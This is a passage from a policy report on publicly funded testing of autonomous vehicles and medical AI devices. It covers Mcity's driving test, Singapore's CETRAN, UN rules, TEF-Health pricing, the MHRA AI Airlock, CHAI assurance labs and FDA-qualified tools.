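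In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) explain that they wanted a new way to assess safety because crash-test ratings and most engineering standards deal with how well a car protects its occupants or whether its components work. An automated car with perfect sensors can still make a bad decision, such as braking so hard that the car behind hits it.

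In the cut-in test, the testers control only the other car, because they treat the automated vehicle as a black box and can't set its speed. Each test case combines a gap between the cars with a difference in their speeds. The researchers used 11,701 cut-ins from a dataset of recorded driving to see which combinations occur. For each combination, they calculated how hard the automated vehicle would have to brake to avoid a collision and compared that with how hard human drivers braked. A case is medium risk if between 1% and 10% of the recorded cut-ins involved braking that hard, and high risk if fewer than 1% did. The testers leave out trivial cases and those that would require harder braking than any observed from human drivers, and they pick more cases from the high-risk range. They run each case three times, and the vehicle fails the whole test if it collides in any run.

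The published version has fourteen such situations, representing crash types that account for 63.3% of crashes reported in the county around Ann Arbor in 2021. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, applied the test to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in a simulated copy of Mcity. It passed six. It failed when a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, colliding 79% of the time, and when turning left across oncoming traffic, colliding less than 3% of the time. A system can also pass despite driving poorly. Autoware passed the cut-in test but over-reacted in 81% of cases.

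The 2025 paper also reported six passes out of fourteen, but not the same six. Autoware had failed on cut-ins and on cars drifting over from a neighbouring lane, and passed on left turns and on merging into a roundabout. All four verdicts were reversed in 2026. The researchers had changed the number of test cases for three of the four situations, and the software may have changed as well. The reversals hardly matter for finding faults, but a regulator that wanted to use the test as a pass mark would need to know what caused them.

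### Making rare dangers frequent

Drivers in Michigan crash about three times per million miles. A car that drove equally well would go about 330,000 miles between crashes, and estimating its crash rate reliably would take far more than one crash. Feng, Sun and colleagues found a way to shorten the testing needed (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, *Nature*, 2023).

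They start with a simulation in which the surrounding cars behave as recorded drivers do, including their rare mistakes. A neural network then picks moments at which one of those cars should do something dangerous, and how likely it is to do it. All the other cars carry on as normal. Crashes become far more common than in real traffic, so the researchers correct for that by giving each test drive a weight:

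W(x) = P(x)/q(x) = ∏ₖ P(uₖ|sₖ)/q(uₖ|sₖ)

Here x is one test drive, sₖ is the positions and speeds of every vehicle at step k, and uₖ is what the surrounding cars do next. P is the probability of that behaviour in ordinary traffic, and q is its probability in the test. The estimated crash rate is the sum of the weights of the drives that ended in a crash, divided by the total number of drives.

Suppose a real driver would cut in at a certain moment once in 100,000 times, and the test makes it happen once in ten. A crash that follows is weighted by the ratio of those rates, 0.0001. If 50 of 1,000 test drives end in such a crash, the raw rate is 5%, but the weighted estimate is 50 × 0.0001 / 1,000, or five crashes per million drives. The estimate leaves out crashes caused by manoeuvres that the test never includes, so the correction works only if every manoeuvre that could cause a crash in ordinary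 traffic has some chance of occurring in the test.

Training the network was the hard part, because it can learn nothing from the uneventful moments that make up almost all driving. The researchers deleted those moments and joined up the rest. In one experiment this removed 99.3% of the time steps, and the network learned to cause crashes where a standard method had made no progress. For the actual test, they rewarded the network for making the final estimate more precise, not for causing as many crashes as possible. A version trained only on drives it had generated itself caused more and more crashes and ended up underestimating the true rate.

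On a simulated two-lane highway, testing in ordinary traffic would have taken 190 million short drives to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%. The accelerated test took 91,000, roughly 2,100 times fewer. The team then ran a real car using Autoware on two test tracks, with virtual traffic around it. Reaching the same precision took 117 runs at Mcity and 156 at the American Center for Mobility. Without acceleration, it would have taken more than 20 million runs at either track, over 100,000 times as many.

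These figures compare the accelerated test with simulated ordinary traffic, so the estimate can only be as realistic as the simulation. Feng and colleagues varied the roads and the other vehicles, but not other conditions such as the weather. Liu and colleagues later checked their own simulation against Michigan crash data. The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the data. That is a close match for people driving among people, but it is less clear that simulated drivers respond to a hesitant automated car as real drivers would.

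This method put Autoware's crash rate at about one every 330 miles, a thousand times worse than the average human driver's. The test also revealed faults that nobody had thought to look for. In one small roundabout, the car froze whenever another vehicle entered at a particular angle and distance. Autoware's developers fixed the bug after the researchers reported it. The car also stopped in the middle of a junction because it predicted that another car would run a red light.

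### Who has taken the test

Mcity has also tried the method on commercial vehicles. In 2023, Michigan Engineering's *Automated shuttle planned for Detroit starts safety testing at Mcity* announced several months of testing for a May Mobility shuttle identical to those that would carry passengers in Detroit. An opinion article from Mcity in The Hill says that a range of commercial systems had taken the driving test, and that testers found several deficiencies that required software changes. The article is the most direct evidence that an American public track has changed how firms' vehicles behave, although it comes from the people who designed the test.

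Most of the detailed results are for Autoware, which Liu and colleagues chose because it is open to researchers. They concede it may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's. Wang, Rahimi and colleagues also used a version of Autoware in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Behavioral Competence of an Automated Vehicle* (2024), which combined the Mcity driving test with another scoring method.

The Mcity team tested a Tesla Model 3 running the company's Full Self-Driving software on its physical track. The car faced an oncoming vehicle turning across its path and a child-sized dummy crossing the road, five times each, at about 20 miles an hour. It stopped safely in all ten runs, which are too few to say much about Tesla's safety. But the testers attached only a GPS receiver to the car and needed no data from its software, so anyone with a suitable track could test a car that is on sale, whether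 or not its maker agreed. Robotaxis are harder to test this way, because companies like Waymo do not sell them.

Henry Liu, who directs Mcity, wants the federal government to make a test of this kind compulsory, but it has not done so. He told Fortune (2024) that Europe and China already had basic third-party tests while the United States relied on companies to certify themselves.

### Singapore's compulsory track test

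Singapore's government and Nanyang Technological University set up the Centre of Excellence for Testing and Research of Autonomous Vehicles (CETRAN) in 2016 and opened its two-hectare test track a year later. The Land Transport Authority (LTA), which regulates the roads, states in *Autonomous Vehicles* that every automated vehicle must be assessed there before it goes on the road. The LTA and CETRAN devised the assessments with advice from the traffic police.

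The first test, Milestone 1, checks basic manoeuvres. Loi (2025), in *How self-driving vehicles are tested before hitting the road*, described a vehicle dealing with a person on a zebra crossing, a jaywalking dummy and another dummy standing in the road. If a firm's model has operated in similar service for at least a year, with several vehicles, the firm can then seek permission to run without anyone on board after a demonstration, reviews of its documents and remote control room, and monitored driving on its intended route. A firm without such a record must keep an operator in the vehicle until it has passed Milestone 2, which adds simulation, harder manoeuvres and a road test, and then built up a good record for a fixed period. It is reasonable to ask more of an unproven vehicle, but this means entrants face a longer process than incumbents.

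CETRAN also helps to write the national guidelines, Technical Reference 68 (TR 68). According to the centre's own slides, presented by de Boer (2024), it is the technical lead on TR 68, operates the track, tests vehicles on the LTA's behalf and supports developers. Combining these roles in one publicly funded body is an efficient way to turn what testers learn into a shared method, but a regulator would want to watch for conflicts of interest because CETRAN helps the firms whose vehicles it tests.

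Industry had a large part in TR 68 from the start. LTA's *Singapore Develops Provisional National Standards to Guide Development of Fully Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) described the first edition, from January 2019, as an industry-led effort. According to an LTA list (2021), the experts who revised it in 2021 came from CETRAN, the police and the road safety council, but also from the robotaxi developer Motional, the parts maker Continental, Siemens Mobility and the country's two big public transport operators.

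Singapore's technical reference for automated vehicles, TR 68, has less force than the track test. In a parliamentary answer in May 2026, published as the Ministry of Transport's *LTA's Quantifiable Safety Metrics and AV Standards Governing AI Decision-Making* (2026), acting transport minister Jeffrey Siow described TR 68 as guidelines, last updated in 2021 and now under review. Passing the track test lets a vehicle onto the road, but before it may carry passengers or go driverless, it must cover enough distance on its actual route without a safety operator stepping in, and handle the traffic situations it meets there.

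Passing has some commercial value. The transport company ComfortDelGro announced that its shuttles had completed Milestone 1, and its chief executive, quoted by TechNode Global, said this highlighted the group's "dedication to innovation, safety, and operational excellence". The public can learn from such an announcement that a vehicle passed, but not how well it did.

Vehicles that pass the track test can still have problems on the road. In November 2026 the LTA told the ride-hailing company Grab to pause some of its testing after a near miss with a schoolgirl, according to CNA's *LTA directs Grab to pause some AV testing after near miss* (2026). A month later the LTA's first safety report listed seven incidents involving automated vehicles, none of which caused injury or death, according to CNA's *Seven autonomous vehicle incidents flagged in LTA's first report* (2026). That is encouraging,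 but it is little evidence of the track test's effect, because every vehicle has to take the test and Singapore has no untested vehicles for comparison.

### A German route into international standards

Germany's PEGASUS project, which the economics ministry supported from 2016 to 2019, is the clearest European example of a publicly funded test method that spread. BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen took part, along with the supplier Bosch, the testing company TÜV SÜD and several research institutes. To approve a car that drives itself on a motorway, they proposed dividing traffic into scenarios and testing each one in simulation, on a proving ground or on the road, whichever suited it.

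German researchers described a driving scenario in six layers: the shape of the road, its furniture and rules, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, the weather and other surroundings, and digital information. Researchers elsewhere have also used the scheme. Feng and colleagues in Michigan, for example, used it to explain the limits of their own test, which covered only the road's shape and the moving objects.

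The international standard ISO 34502, published in 2022, also sets out a way of testing by scenario. Japan led the work on it and had its own scenario project, so PEGASUS was at most one influence among several. A method of describing and sorting tests spread internationally, and proving grounds were only one of the places to run those tests. Carmakers that already belonged to PEGASUS had a head start in using the method.

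Liu and colleagues consider ISO 34502 useful but insufficient, because a list of predetermined scenarios can't show how often a vehicle will crash. They write that a British paper from the Connected Places Catapult, a publicly backed innovation centre, makes the same case for judging behaviour but lacks the definitions and practical methods needed to do it.

### Permits and crash reports in the United States

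California judges companies largely by what they do on public roads. Under rules approved in April 2026, a manufacturer must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to deploy. The minimum for each phase is 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones (Fredly 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*).

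Fifty thousand miles is a weak test of crash risk. At Michigan's human crash rate, an average driver would expect 0.15 crashes over that distance. A system five times as dangerous would expect 0.75, and would have none nearly half the time. The requirement does make a firm show that it can run vehicles on real streets for a while, which track tests cannot show. Waymo, by comparison, drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to a paper from the California Assembly Transportation Committee.

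The main national instrument is the Standing General Order of 2021, under which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving. According to NHTSA, an amendment that took effect in June 2025 requires companies to report the most severe crashes within five days and the rest monthly. Minor crashes involving fully automated systems must be reported only if property damage exceeds a threshold, several companies need not report the same crash unless they have different information, and companies with no crashes no longer have to file a monthly report saying so. In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025), the consumer group Consumer Reports welcomed the order's survival but complained that the changes removed some reporting requirements and did little to address underreporting.

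The order counts crashes but not miles, which is its larger weakness. The California committee put the number of crashes reported over twelve months at 927, and nobody can tell from that figure alone whether the vehicles are safer than human drivers. NHTSA has planned to make the order a permanent rule and, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*, was considering whether to require companies to report fleet size and miles travelled too.

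Crash reports can lead to investigations. In May 2026 NHTSA opened one into the developer Avride after crashes in Texas, according to the law firm Covington (2026). The agency was concerned about how the system changes lanes and how it responds to vehicles entering its lane and to stationary objects partly blocking the way. Mcity's driving test covers the last two. A compulsory track test might have exposed such faults before the crashes, though the reversed verdict on Autoware's cut-ins suggests that the test would first need to become more consistent.

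The federal government proposed a voluntary programme for automated vehicles, called AV STEP, in the last days of the Biden administration. NHTSA withdrew it in June 2026. Industry comments had suggested that few companies would join, and safety groups thought a voluntary scheme was too weak.

Companies fill some of the gap themselves. Waymo has published comparisons of its driverless cars with human drivers over tens of millions of miles, and reports far fewer injury crashes. These results matter most to the public, but Liu and colleagues point out that companies have released limited information about their testing before deployment, and outsiders often can't see the specific protocols.

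### The United Nations rules

In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, monitor their vehicles in service and fit a device that records safety data. They must also use simulation, track testing and trials on real roads to show that the automated system drives at least as well as a competent human.

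Japan's representative told the forum in March that the draft rules rely more on safety management, a documented argument that the vehicle is safe, and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The rules set no standard test. They require some form of track testing, but a manufacturer can do it on its own track, so they would not require Waymo to move from its proving ground in Arizona to a public one.

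A good argument for this approach is that vehicles differ in where and how they drive, and a fixed exam encourages firms to train for it. But an audited management system is another fixed cost that burdens small firms most, whereas Mcity's test needs only the vehicle and a track. China's representative told the forum that her country was preparing a national regulation based on the UN text but with more detailed provisions, so firms selling there may face more prescriptive tests.

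The rules are not yet in force everywhere. One text, a regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale, went to those countries in July 2026 and becomes final unless enough of them object within six months. The United States voted for the other, but Covington notes that it has no legal force there until NHTSA issues its own rule, which could take years.

### Do vehicles that pass a track test crash less?

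Nobody has yet answered this question, because the public test results and the crash data concern different vehicles. Autoware has a detailed public test score but no large commercial fleet whose crash record could confirm it. Waymo has extensive crash data with low injury figures, but it developed its cars with private tracks, simulation and enormous mileage. If those figures are right, a firm with enough money can build a safe automated car without a public proving ground.

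A small firm cannot collect 60 million miles to show that its vehicles are safe, so an accelerated test that predicted crash rates would help entrants most. Researchers could check whether Mcity's does so by testing several companies' vehicles before launch and comparing the scores with crashes per mile over the following years. Singapore already has much of what this requires: one track that every vehicle must use, a data recorder in each vehicle, and a regulator that monitors them on the road. The LTA would need to publish test scores and distances driven alongside its count of incidents.

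## Who gets into publicly funded test beds for medical devices, and on what terms?

Nearly all the users of Europe's main publicly funded test bed for health AI are small organisations, and small firms there pay less than large ones. EU subsidy law more or less requires this discount. But small firms still have to cover most of the other costs of bringing a device to market.

### TEF-Health and its price list

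The Testing and Experimentation Facility for Health AI and Robotics (TEF-Health) is a network of hospitals, universities, research centres and testing organisations, coordinated by the Charité hospital in Berlin. It began in January 2023 as a five-year project. TEF-Health's *About* lists 52 partners and a budget of €60 million. The EU pays half of the partners' costs, and their own governments cover most of the rest. Sister facilities serve farming, manufacturing and cities, and the European Commission's *Testing and Experimentation Facilities* puts the cost of all four at more than €220 million.

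The partners offer 346 services. A firm can watch clinicians use its product in Charité's 1,600-square-metre simulation centre, check in a Belgian laboratory whether a device's electronics interfere with other equipment, or hire hospital staff to annotate patient data. Many of the services are advice, for instance on EU rules or study design.

EU law restricts state aid, meaning public subsidies that favour particular firms, but it makes exceptions for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which have fewer than 250 employees. The TEF-Health partners in each country draw up a price list. Large companies pay the listed price, SMEs pay less, and the difference counts as aid to the SME. TEF-Health's *Unlocking Health* (2026) gives the Belgian prices, of which these are a sample:

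| Service | Provider | Full price | SME price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching software for security flaws | CETIC, a research centre | €1,144 a day | €858 a day |
| Electromagnetic testing in a simulated room | Multitel, a research centre | €1,400–2,000 a day | €1,100–1,700 a day |
| Biostatistics | HUmani, a group of five hospitals | €265 an hour | €202 an hour |
| AI evaluation | VITO, a research organisation | €175 an hour | €0–100 an hour |

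Most of these discounts are modest. Ten days of security testing at CETIC would cost a large company €11,440 and a small one €8,580. The Commission originally planned to let SMEs use the facilities for free, according to its guidance, reproduced in TEF-Health's *Concept of Testing and Experimentation Facilities*.

One French partner has given SMEs a better deal. In *TEF-Health Call #3* (2026), Health Data Hub, France's national gateway to health data, offered successful applicants free help with legal procedures, three years of secure computing space, and support in using patient databases, including the national health data system. So what a small firm pays depends on which country's experts it needs. In *Interim Evaluation of the Digital Europe Programme*, a study for the Commission, Simmonds, Zeqo and colleagues (2026) call setting an accessible price for SMEs a "significant challenge".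 Overheads differ from site to site, and the state aid rules complicate the final price, especially when the customer comes from another country.

An SME also cannot get the reduced price if it has already received more than €300,000 in state aid over three years. At CETIC, the discount is worth €286 a day, so a firm would need more than a thousand days of testing to reach that limit through the discount alone. The limit is more of a problem for a start-up that has relied on public grants.

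### The conditions for a free place

The French call was open only to SMEs established in the EU or the wider European Economic Area that had no owners from outside it. A start-up that had sold even a small stake to an American venture fund would not qualify. The Belgian discount has no such condition in its published criteria, but TEF-Health's *Eligibility declarations* include a confirmation that nobody outside the EU holds shares in the firm. The ownership rule makes sense as a way to strengthen European industry and "digital sovereignty", which the Commission wants the facilities to do, but it has little to do with safety.

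A jury then scored the eligible projects from 1 to 7 on thirteen criteria. Jurors could not give a 4, so every score had to be above or below the midpoint. The product counted for 30 points out of 100, including its novelty, technical soundness and the medical need for it. The team and the maturity of the project counted for 25, and one criterion in that group was previous experience of projects that reuse health data. Another ten points depended on having enough staff and resources to benefit from the help. These criteria are sensible for allocating expensive free services, but they favour better-resourced small firms over the newest ones.

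### Who has used it

TEF-Health's *Impact*, which draws live figures from the network's booking platform, reports that partners have contracted to provide 158 services and have served 100 organisations. Of the 98 organisations whose size is known, 95% are SMEs. According to CIDETEC, a Spanish research centre, SMEs also make up about 95% of Europe's 26,000 medical technology companies, so they use the network roughly in proportion to their numbers.

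That is still evidence against the suspicion that public facilities mainly serve big companies. It is weaker evidence about new entrants, because an SME with 200 employees that has sold the same device for twenty years is also an incumbent, and it gets the same discount as a start-up.

The network's hundred customers are a tiny part of the industry, even allowing for the many device makers that use no AI or robotics. The whole €60 million divided by 158 services is about €380,000 per service. This overstates the eventual cost per service, since the project runs until the end of 2027 and some of the money went into platforms and datasets that later customers will use. But it is a lot of public money for services that often sell for around €1,000 a day.

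Only 23 of the 158 services crossed a national border. This fits the Commission's earlier finding that companies seldom know what test facilities outside their own region can offer. National funding and price lists probably also discourage cross-border use.

TEF-Health also reports that products gain an average of 0.9 technology readiness levels per service, on a nine-point scale that runs from a basic principle to an approved system in production. But the scale measures how close a product is to market, not how safe it is, and products under active development would normally have moved up it anyway.

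Most users' names are confidential. TEF-Health even shows countries in broad bands, because a more precise map could identify a customer. One of the few users it has named is Median Technologies, a French company whose software analyses medical images for signs of cancer. France's national testing laboratory, LNE, reviewed the documents describing how Median develops and evaluates its software, and found that some information was missing. According to EBRAINS's *Service Provider's Pitches #1*, LNE then measured the software's performance on validated datasets. Testing on such data is probably the most valuable help for a small firm, because good medical test data is hard to get at any price.

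### What happens when the EU money runs out

TEF-Health can offer free services only while the funded project lasts. The Commission required every applicant to submit a business plan for the period afterwards. At a European Commission (2026) webinar in July 2026, the coordinator, Petra Ritter, presented slides with the line "To continue past 2027". Under the project's roadmap, TEF-Health would operate across Europe from 2028 and publish standards for AI in medical devices. Neither the slides nor the roadmap includes a source of funding. Simmonds and colleagues list survival beyond the initial funding among the assumptions on which the facilities' success depends. If the subsidy ends, a small firm at CETIC would presumably pay the full €1,144 a day, and one using France's health data gateway would go from paying nothing to paying the market rate.

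The EU has had trouble before with planning how test beds will stay open after their funding ends. From 2018 it funded several "Open Innovation Test Beds" for medical technology, meant to give companies affordable access to testing through a single point of contact. One of them, TBMED, concentrated on high-risk devices and ran from January 2019 to August 2023. It cost €9.5 million, of which the EU paid €8.5 million, according to CORDIS (2023), the EU's research information service. About three months before the end, the team was still finishing its plan for staying open and was asking other test beds about joining forces. In CORDIS's *A test bed for high-risk medical devices*, team member Loinaz said, "We hope to be live in no time," and reported that the difficult devices used as case studies were closer to the market.

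A second test bed, MDOT, helped small makers of implants and inhalation devices with new EU rules. The EU's call for medical test beds asked for at least 20% more SME users at existing sites, according to CORDIS. That target could show whether more small firms gained access, but a test bed could meet it without improving device safety.

### Britain's AI Airlock

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in Britain, runs a much smaller scheme called the AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox that also tests products. The agency wants to find out where its rules fit AI badly. MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) describes the scheme as "not a route to market".

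Applicants to the pilot, which ran from April 2024 to March 2025, had to show that their device could benefit patients and the National Health Service (NHS), that it was novel, and that it raised a regulatory problem ready for testing. MHRA chose five products and said that selection did not mean approval. One company, Lenus Health, later withdrew. The others were Philips Healthcare, part of a Dutch multinational, and three much smaller firms, AutoMedica, OncoFlow and Newton's Tree. MHRA's *AI Airlock pilot cohort* describes one product that suggests treatments and investigations to clinicians from a verified body of knowledge and gives no answer when it has too little information.

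The second phase of the AI Airlock ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and attracted 51 applications. According to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), 76% came from micro and small enterprises and 8% from large ones, with the rest mostly from universities and the NHS. After interviews, MHRA chose seven. It wanted several products for each of three regulatory problems, so an applicant's chances depended partly on whether its product raised one of them.

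| Product (maker) | What it does | Main question | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORTUS (Tortus AI) | Turns consultations into clinical notes | When does note-taking become clinical advice? | Full |
| Nu & Aegis (Numan) | Talks to and monitors people losing weight | When does a wellness product become a medical device? | Workshop |
| Safe Summarisation (NHS England) | Writes hospital discharge summaries | How should updates and performance be monitored? | Full |
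| Eye2Gene | Detects genetic eye disease | How can a maker monitor a product with few patients? | Workshop |
| DeepX AI (DeepX Health) | Sorts skin lesions by cancer risk | How can monitoring detect bias between skin tones? | Workshop |
| PANProfiler Colorectal (Panakeia) | Reads tissue slides for cancer | Which measures of accuracy make sense? | Full |
| Octopath | Reads tissue slides for cancer | Can one evaluation method suit many algorithms? | Workshop |

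None of the seven makers is a device multinational like Philips, and one is a public body. Three products had about five months of testing on controlled data and in realistic settings, while the other four were only discussed at a workshop with regulators, clinicians and other experts. Even the "real-world" tests used past or synthetic data and were kept apart from patient care.

TORTUS had two safety mechanisms. One removed invented content from the notes, and it worked in both the controlled tests and realistic use. The other was meant to stop people manipulating the system into doing things outside its purpose. It worked well in the controlled tests but made no significant difference in realistic use, because the clinicians weren't trying to manipulate it. MHRA's advisers concluded that a firm can end up preparing for rare attacks and overlooking the ordinary variation that occurs in practice.

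MHRA also reports that about 39% of real-world notes contained material outside the product's stated purpose when TORTUS ran without active guardrails, compared with 20% with them. It is unclear how this drop fits with the failure of the second mechanism. The full case study should settle this, and MHRA said it would publish all seven case studies separately.

The Airlock is far more open about its users than TEF-Health. MHRA names the products, the questions and some of the failures, so a competitor that was turned away can still learn from TORTUS. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) also includes the pilot's four case studies, though it does not count as formal guidance. This openness weakens the usual worry about selective access, but the seven participants still got months of conversation with the people who write the rules, which nobody can publish.

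Woodnewton, a research agency, evaluated the second phase for MHRA. Participants were very satisfied but complained of administrative work, and technical experts thought testing needed six to twelve months. Their most consistent request was for MHRA to turn the findings into clear guidance. Guidance is the part of the scheme that matters most to firms outside it, because it applies to everybody. MHRA has made it a priority and has funding for three more years from April 2026.

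### Who should judge health AI? The American dispute

In 2024, American start-ups made the most direct accusation that medical testing would entrench incumbents. Their complaint was about a network of laboratories that had not yet opened.

Shah, Halamka and colleagues (2024) had proposed the idea in *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories*, published online by the medical journal *JAMA* in December 2023. They argued that there was plenty of work on standards for health AI but no national mechanism for objectively evaluating products and monitoring their effects. They wanted a public-private partnership to start a network of "assurance laboratories" to do this. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *Increased Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, they also considered government-run laboratories, commercial laboratories, and helping developers to test locally, and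 suggested starting with a few laboratories that tried different approaches.

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a private non-profit organisation, offered to organise the network and sought an official role for its laboratories. Google, Duke Health and several parts of the University of California were represented on its steering committee, according to its *Blueprint for Trustworthy AI Implementation Guidance and Assurance for Healthcare* (2023). Two people who made the case for a national network in the *JAMA* paper also led CHAI. John Halamka, the paper's second author, chaired CHAI's board and was president of the Mayo Clinic Platform, the hospital group's digital business. Brian Anderson, a co-author, became CHAI's chief executive.

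The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) expected to have about 30 laboratories within the year, and Anderson promised public "report cards" on the products, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs*. Duke University's *Formation of Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) as a Nonprofit* named Duke, the Mayo Clinic and Stanford as sites and described a system for certifying and registering AI models.

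Start-ups and their investors objected that CHAI had left them out of the planning, that the laboratories were unproven, and that the organisations running them could gain an unfair advantage, as Reader (2024) reported for Politico. For example, a start-up might have to submit its software for detecting sepsis to the laboratory of a university hospital that has developed a competing product. The hospital would see how the start-up's product works and where it fails, could charge for the test, and might have helped to choose the pass mark.

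The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) proposed certifying laboratories, and its *Building Trust in Health AI* promises a "diverse and independent" network of them. Independence from the developer under test would deal with the worst conflicts of interest, and the report cards would help if they also covered members' own products. But CHAI, whose members included Google and Microsoft, would still decide which laboratories qualified. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, avoids this problem by publishing test methods that any firm can use, so no rival has to run the test.

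The argument mattered because the plan had support in government. Senior federal officials had signed on as observers, and Robert Califf, then the FDA's commissioner, told CHAI's meeting in early March 2024 that he supported its efforts. This gave the laboratories prestige but no legal authority, and it did not commit the government to anything. Califf left office in January 2025 with the change of administration, so an official role for the laboratories would have needed the support of new officials.

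In March 2024 neither side had a track record, and the episode cannot show that assurance laboratories entrench incumbents. The objection is strongest if hospitals refuse to buy uncertified software, because a start-up that distrusts Duke can stay away only while testing is voluntary. But if every hospital does its own testing, the start-up may have to prove itself to each one, and a single certificate that they all accepted could be much cheaper.

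The same objection could arise in Europe, where hospitals and universities also test companies' products through TEF-Health. For now, a poor result does not keep a device off the market, and contracts let firms keep their intellectual property. But TEF-Health's roadmap for 2026 and 2027 includes a model certification process and links with the bodies that approve devices. If those bodies begin to expect a TEF-Health report, who runs the tests will matter much more.

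### What small firms still have to pay for

TEF-Health's other success story shows how much work remains after a product functions well. XOResearch's Cardio.AI software, which analyses heart recordings, was already in use in clinics but could not get the CE mark that a device needs for sale in the EU. A notified body, an organisation that governments authorise to assess devices, had raised questions about the software, and auditors had found faults in the company's quality management system, its procedures for controlling how it designs and maintains its products. Through TEF-Health, the Portuguese institute IPN helped to update the technical documents and correct the faults. The software then got its CE mark, and the company's quality system was certified. This is good evidence that a test bed can help a small firm into the market, though the help was mostly with documents and procedures.

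Clinical evidence is a separate expense. TEF-Health partners can help run studies with patients, usually at a reduced price but not free. A study needing 1,000 hours of clinical staff and 100 hours of a biostatistician at HUmani, the Belgian hospital group, would cost between €74,200 and €83,200 at SME rates, compared with €96,500 to €109,500 at full price. The Airlock does not provide this evidence either, because its tests are not clinical investigations.

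Firms also still have to pay for the notified body's assessment, since TEF-Health does not replace certification bodies, and for their own staff, a cost that applicants explicitly had to cover under the French call. CIDETEC argues that the EU's documentation and clinical testing rules have put many small device makers at risk. As the coordinator of TBMED, it has an interest in saying so, but the argument is economically plausible. A company with one product has to recover all of these costs from that product, while a large manufacturer can put its next device through a quality system that is already certified.

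## Do shared test methods make medical devices safer, or only easier to approve?

The FDA publishes more than 150 tools from its own laboratories, which give American device makers some of their test methods for free. It also vets tools from other organisations so that any company can use them without justifying the method. Approval seems to go faster when companies know what evidence the regulator wants, but no study has shown whether shared methods reduce harm to patients.

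### The FDA's two lists of tools

The FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices* is meant for tests that no recognised standard covers yet. It includes laboratory procedures, calculators and "phantoms", objects that stand in for part of the body. A recent addition is a loop of flowing blood for checking whether a device causes clots. According to an FDA notice, the tools let companies spend their limited resources on finding out how well a product works rather than how to test it. However, the FDA warns that it has not evaluated whether the tools suit any specific use, so a company may still have to persuade reviewers that it chose the right test.

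The FDA can also "qualify" a tool for a stated purpose, called its context of use. Any device maker can then use the tool for that purpose, and the FDA will accept the method without further proof. The rules are in the FDA's *Qualification of Medical Device Development Tools* (2023), which replaced a 2017 version. The FDA's *Medical Device Development Tools (MDDT)* describes two phases. The developer first submits a proposal covering the tool, its context of use and a plan for collecting evidence, and the FDA can comment on the plan. If the FDA accepts the proposal, the developer collects the data and submits them for a decision. The agency publishes a summary of the evidence for each tool it qualifies, including the tool's disadvantages.

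The FDA qualified its first tool in October 2017 and its twenty-first in February 2026, or about two and a half a year. *FDA Medical Device Development Tools (MDDT)* (Chen, 2026) still listed 21 in late July. Eight are questionnaires about patients' symptoms, wellbeing or satisfaction, which mainly help companies show that their products work. Nine are laboratory or computer models, most of which bear on safety, for instance by predicting how much an implant heats up during an MRI scan. The other four are three tests of biological signs and a database of recordings of life-threatening heart rhythms from the University of California San Francisco. A small firm that makes heart monitors would struggle to collect such recordings itself, because these rhythms are rare.

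Anyone may submit a tool to the FDA. The agency's list doesn't identify submitters, though some tools' names reveal them. Apple's tool estimates how often a wearer's heart is in atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm. The FDA has officially recognized it as a reliable measuring instrument for one purpose. A rival can apply on the same terms but has to pay for its own evidence.

The FDA charges nothing for qualification, but the qualified tools are not necessarily free to use. According to FDA slides, the published summary leaves out proprietary information and tells companies whom to contact. One MRI heating model runs on commercial engineering software from Ansys. By contrast, the FDA's laboratories developed a calculator for the toxic risk of colour additives, and a version of it is in the free catalogue.

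### A stand-in for human tissue

High-intensity therapeutic ultrasound destroys diseased tissue by heating it with focused sound waves. A badly aimed or overly strong beam can burn healthy tissue nearby. FDA scientists developed a material that responds to ultrasound much as soft tissue does, and the agency qualified it as a medical device development tool in July 2019. It was the first of the FDA's own tools to qualify, according to *First FDA-Developed Medical Device Development Tool Receives Qualification* (Mulero, 2019).

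A company can fire its beam into a block of the material, measure how the beam behaves and where heat builds up, adjust the device and try again, all before treating a patient. It can then submit the measurements in its application without having to prove that the material is a fair substitute for tissue, because the FDA has already accepted that. Reviewers can also compare results from companies that use the same material.

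Testing a beam on a block of the material should make the first trials on people safer, since a misdirected beam will show up in the laboratory. But the FDA has qualified only the material and has not set a result that devices must achieve to pass the test. The block also stays still, unlike an organ, which moves as the patient breathes.

### What being first costs

The FDA's list shows when it qualified each tool but not how many companies have used it. So the best evidence on clear requirements concerns guidance documents, which tell companies what evidence the FDA expects for a type of device. Ariel Dora Stern studied their effect in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017). *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (2014), her doctoral thesis, contains an earlier version with detailed tables.

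Her data cover 847 FDA-approved high-risk devices, such as pacemakers and heart valves, that companies submitted between 1977 and 2007. They span 249 product codes, the narrow categories into which the FDA sorts devices. Stern compared the first device in each code with the first one submitted after its approval. She adjusted for the company, the medical specialty, the year, any right to a faster review, and how many devices the company had already taken through the process.

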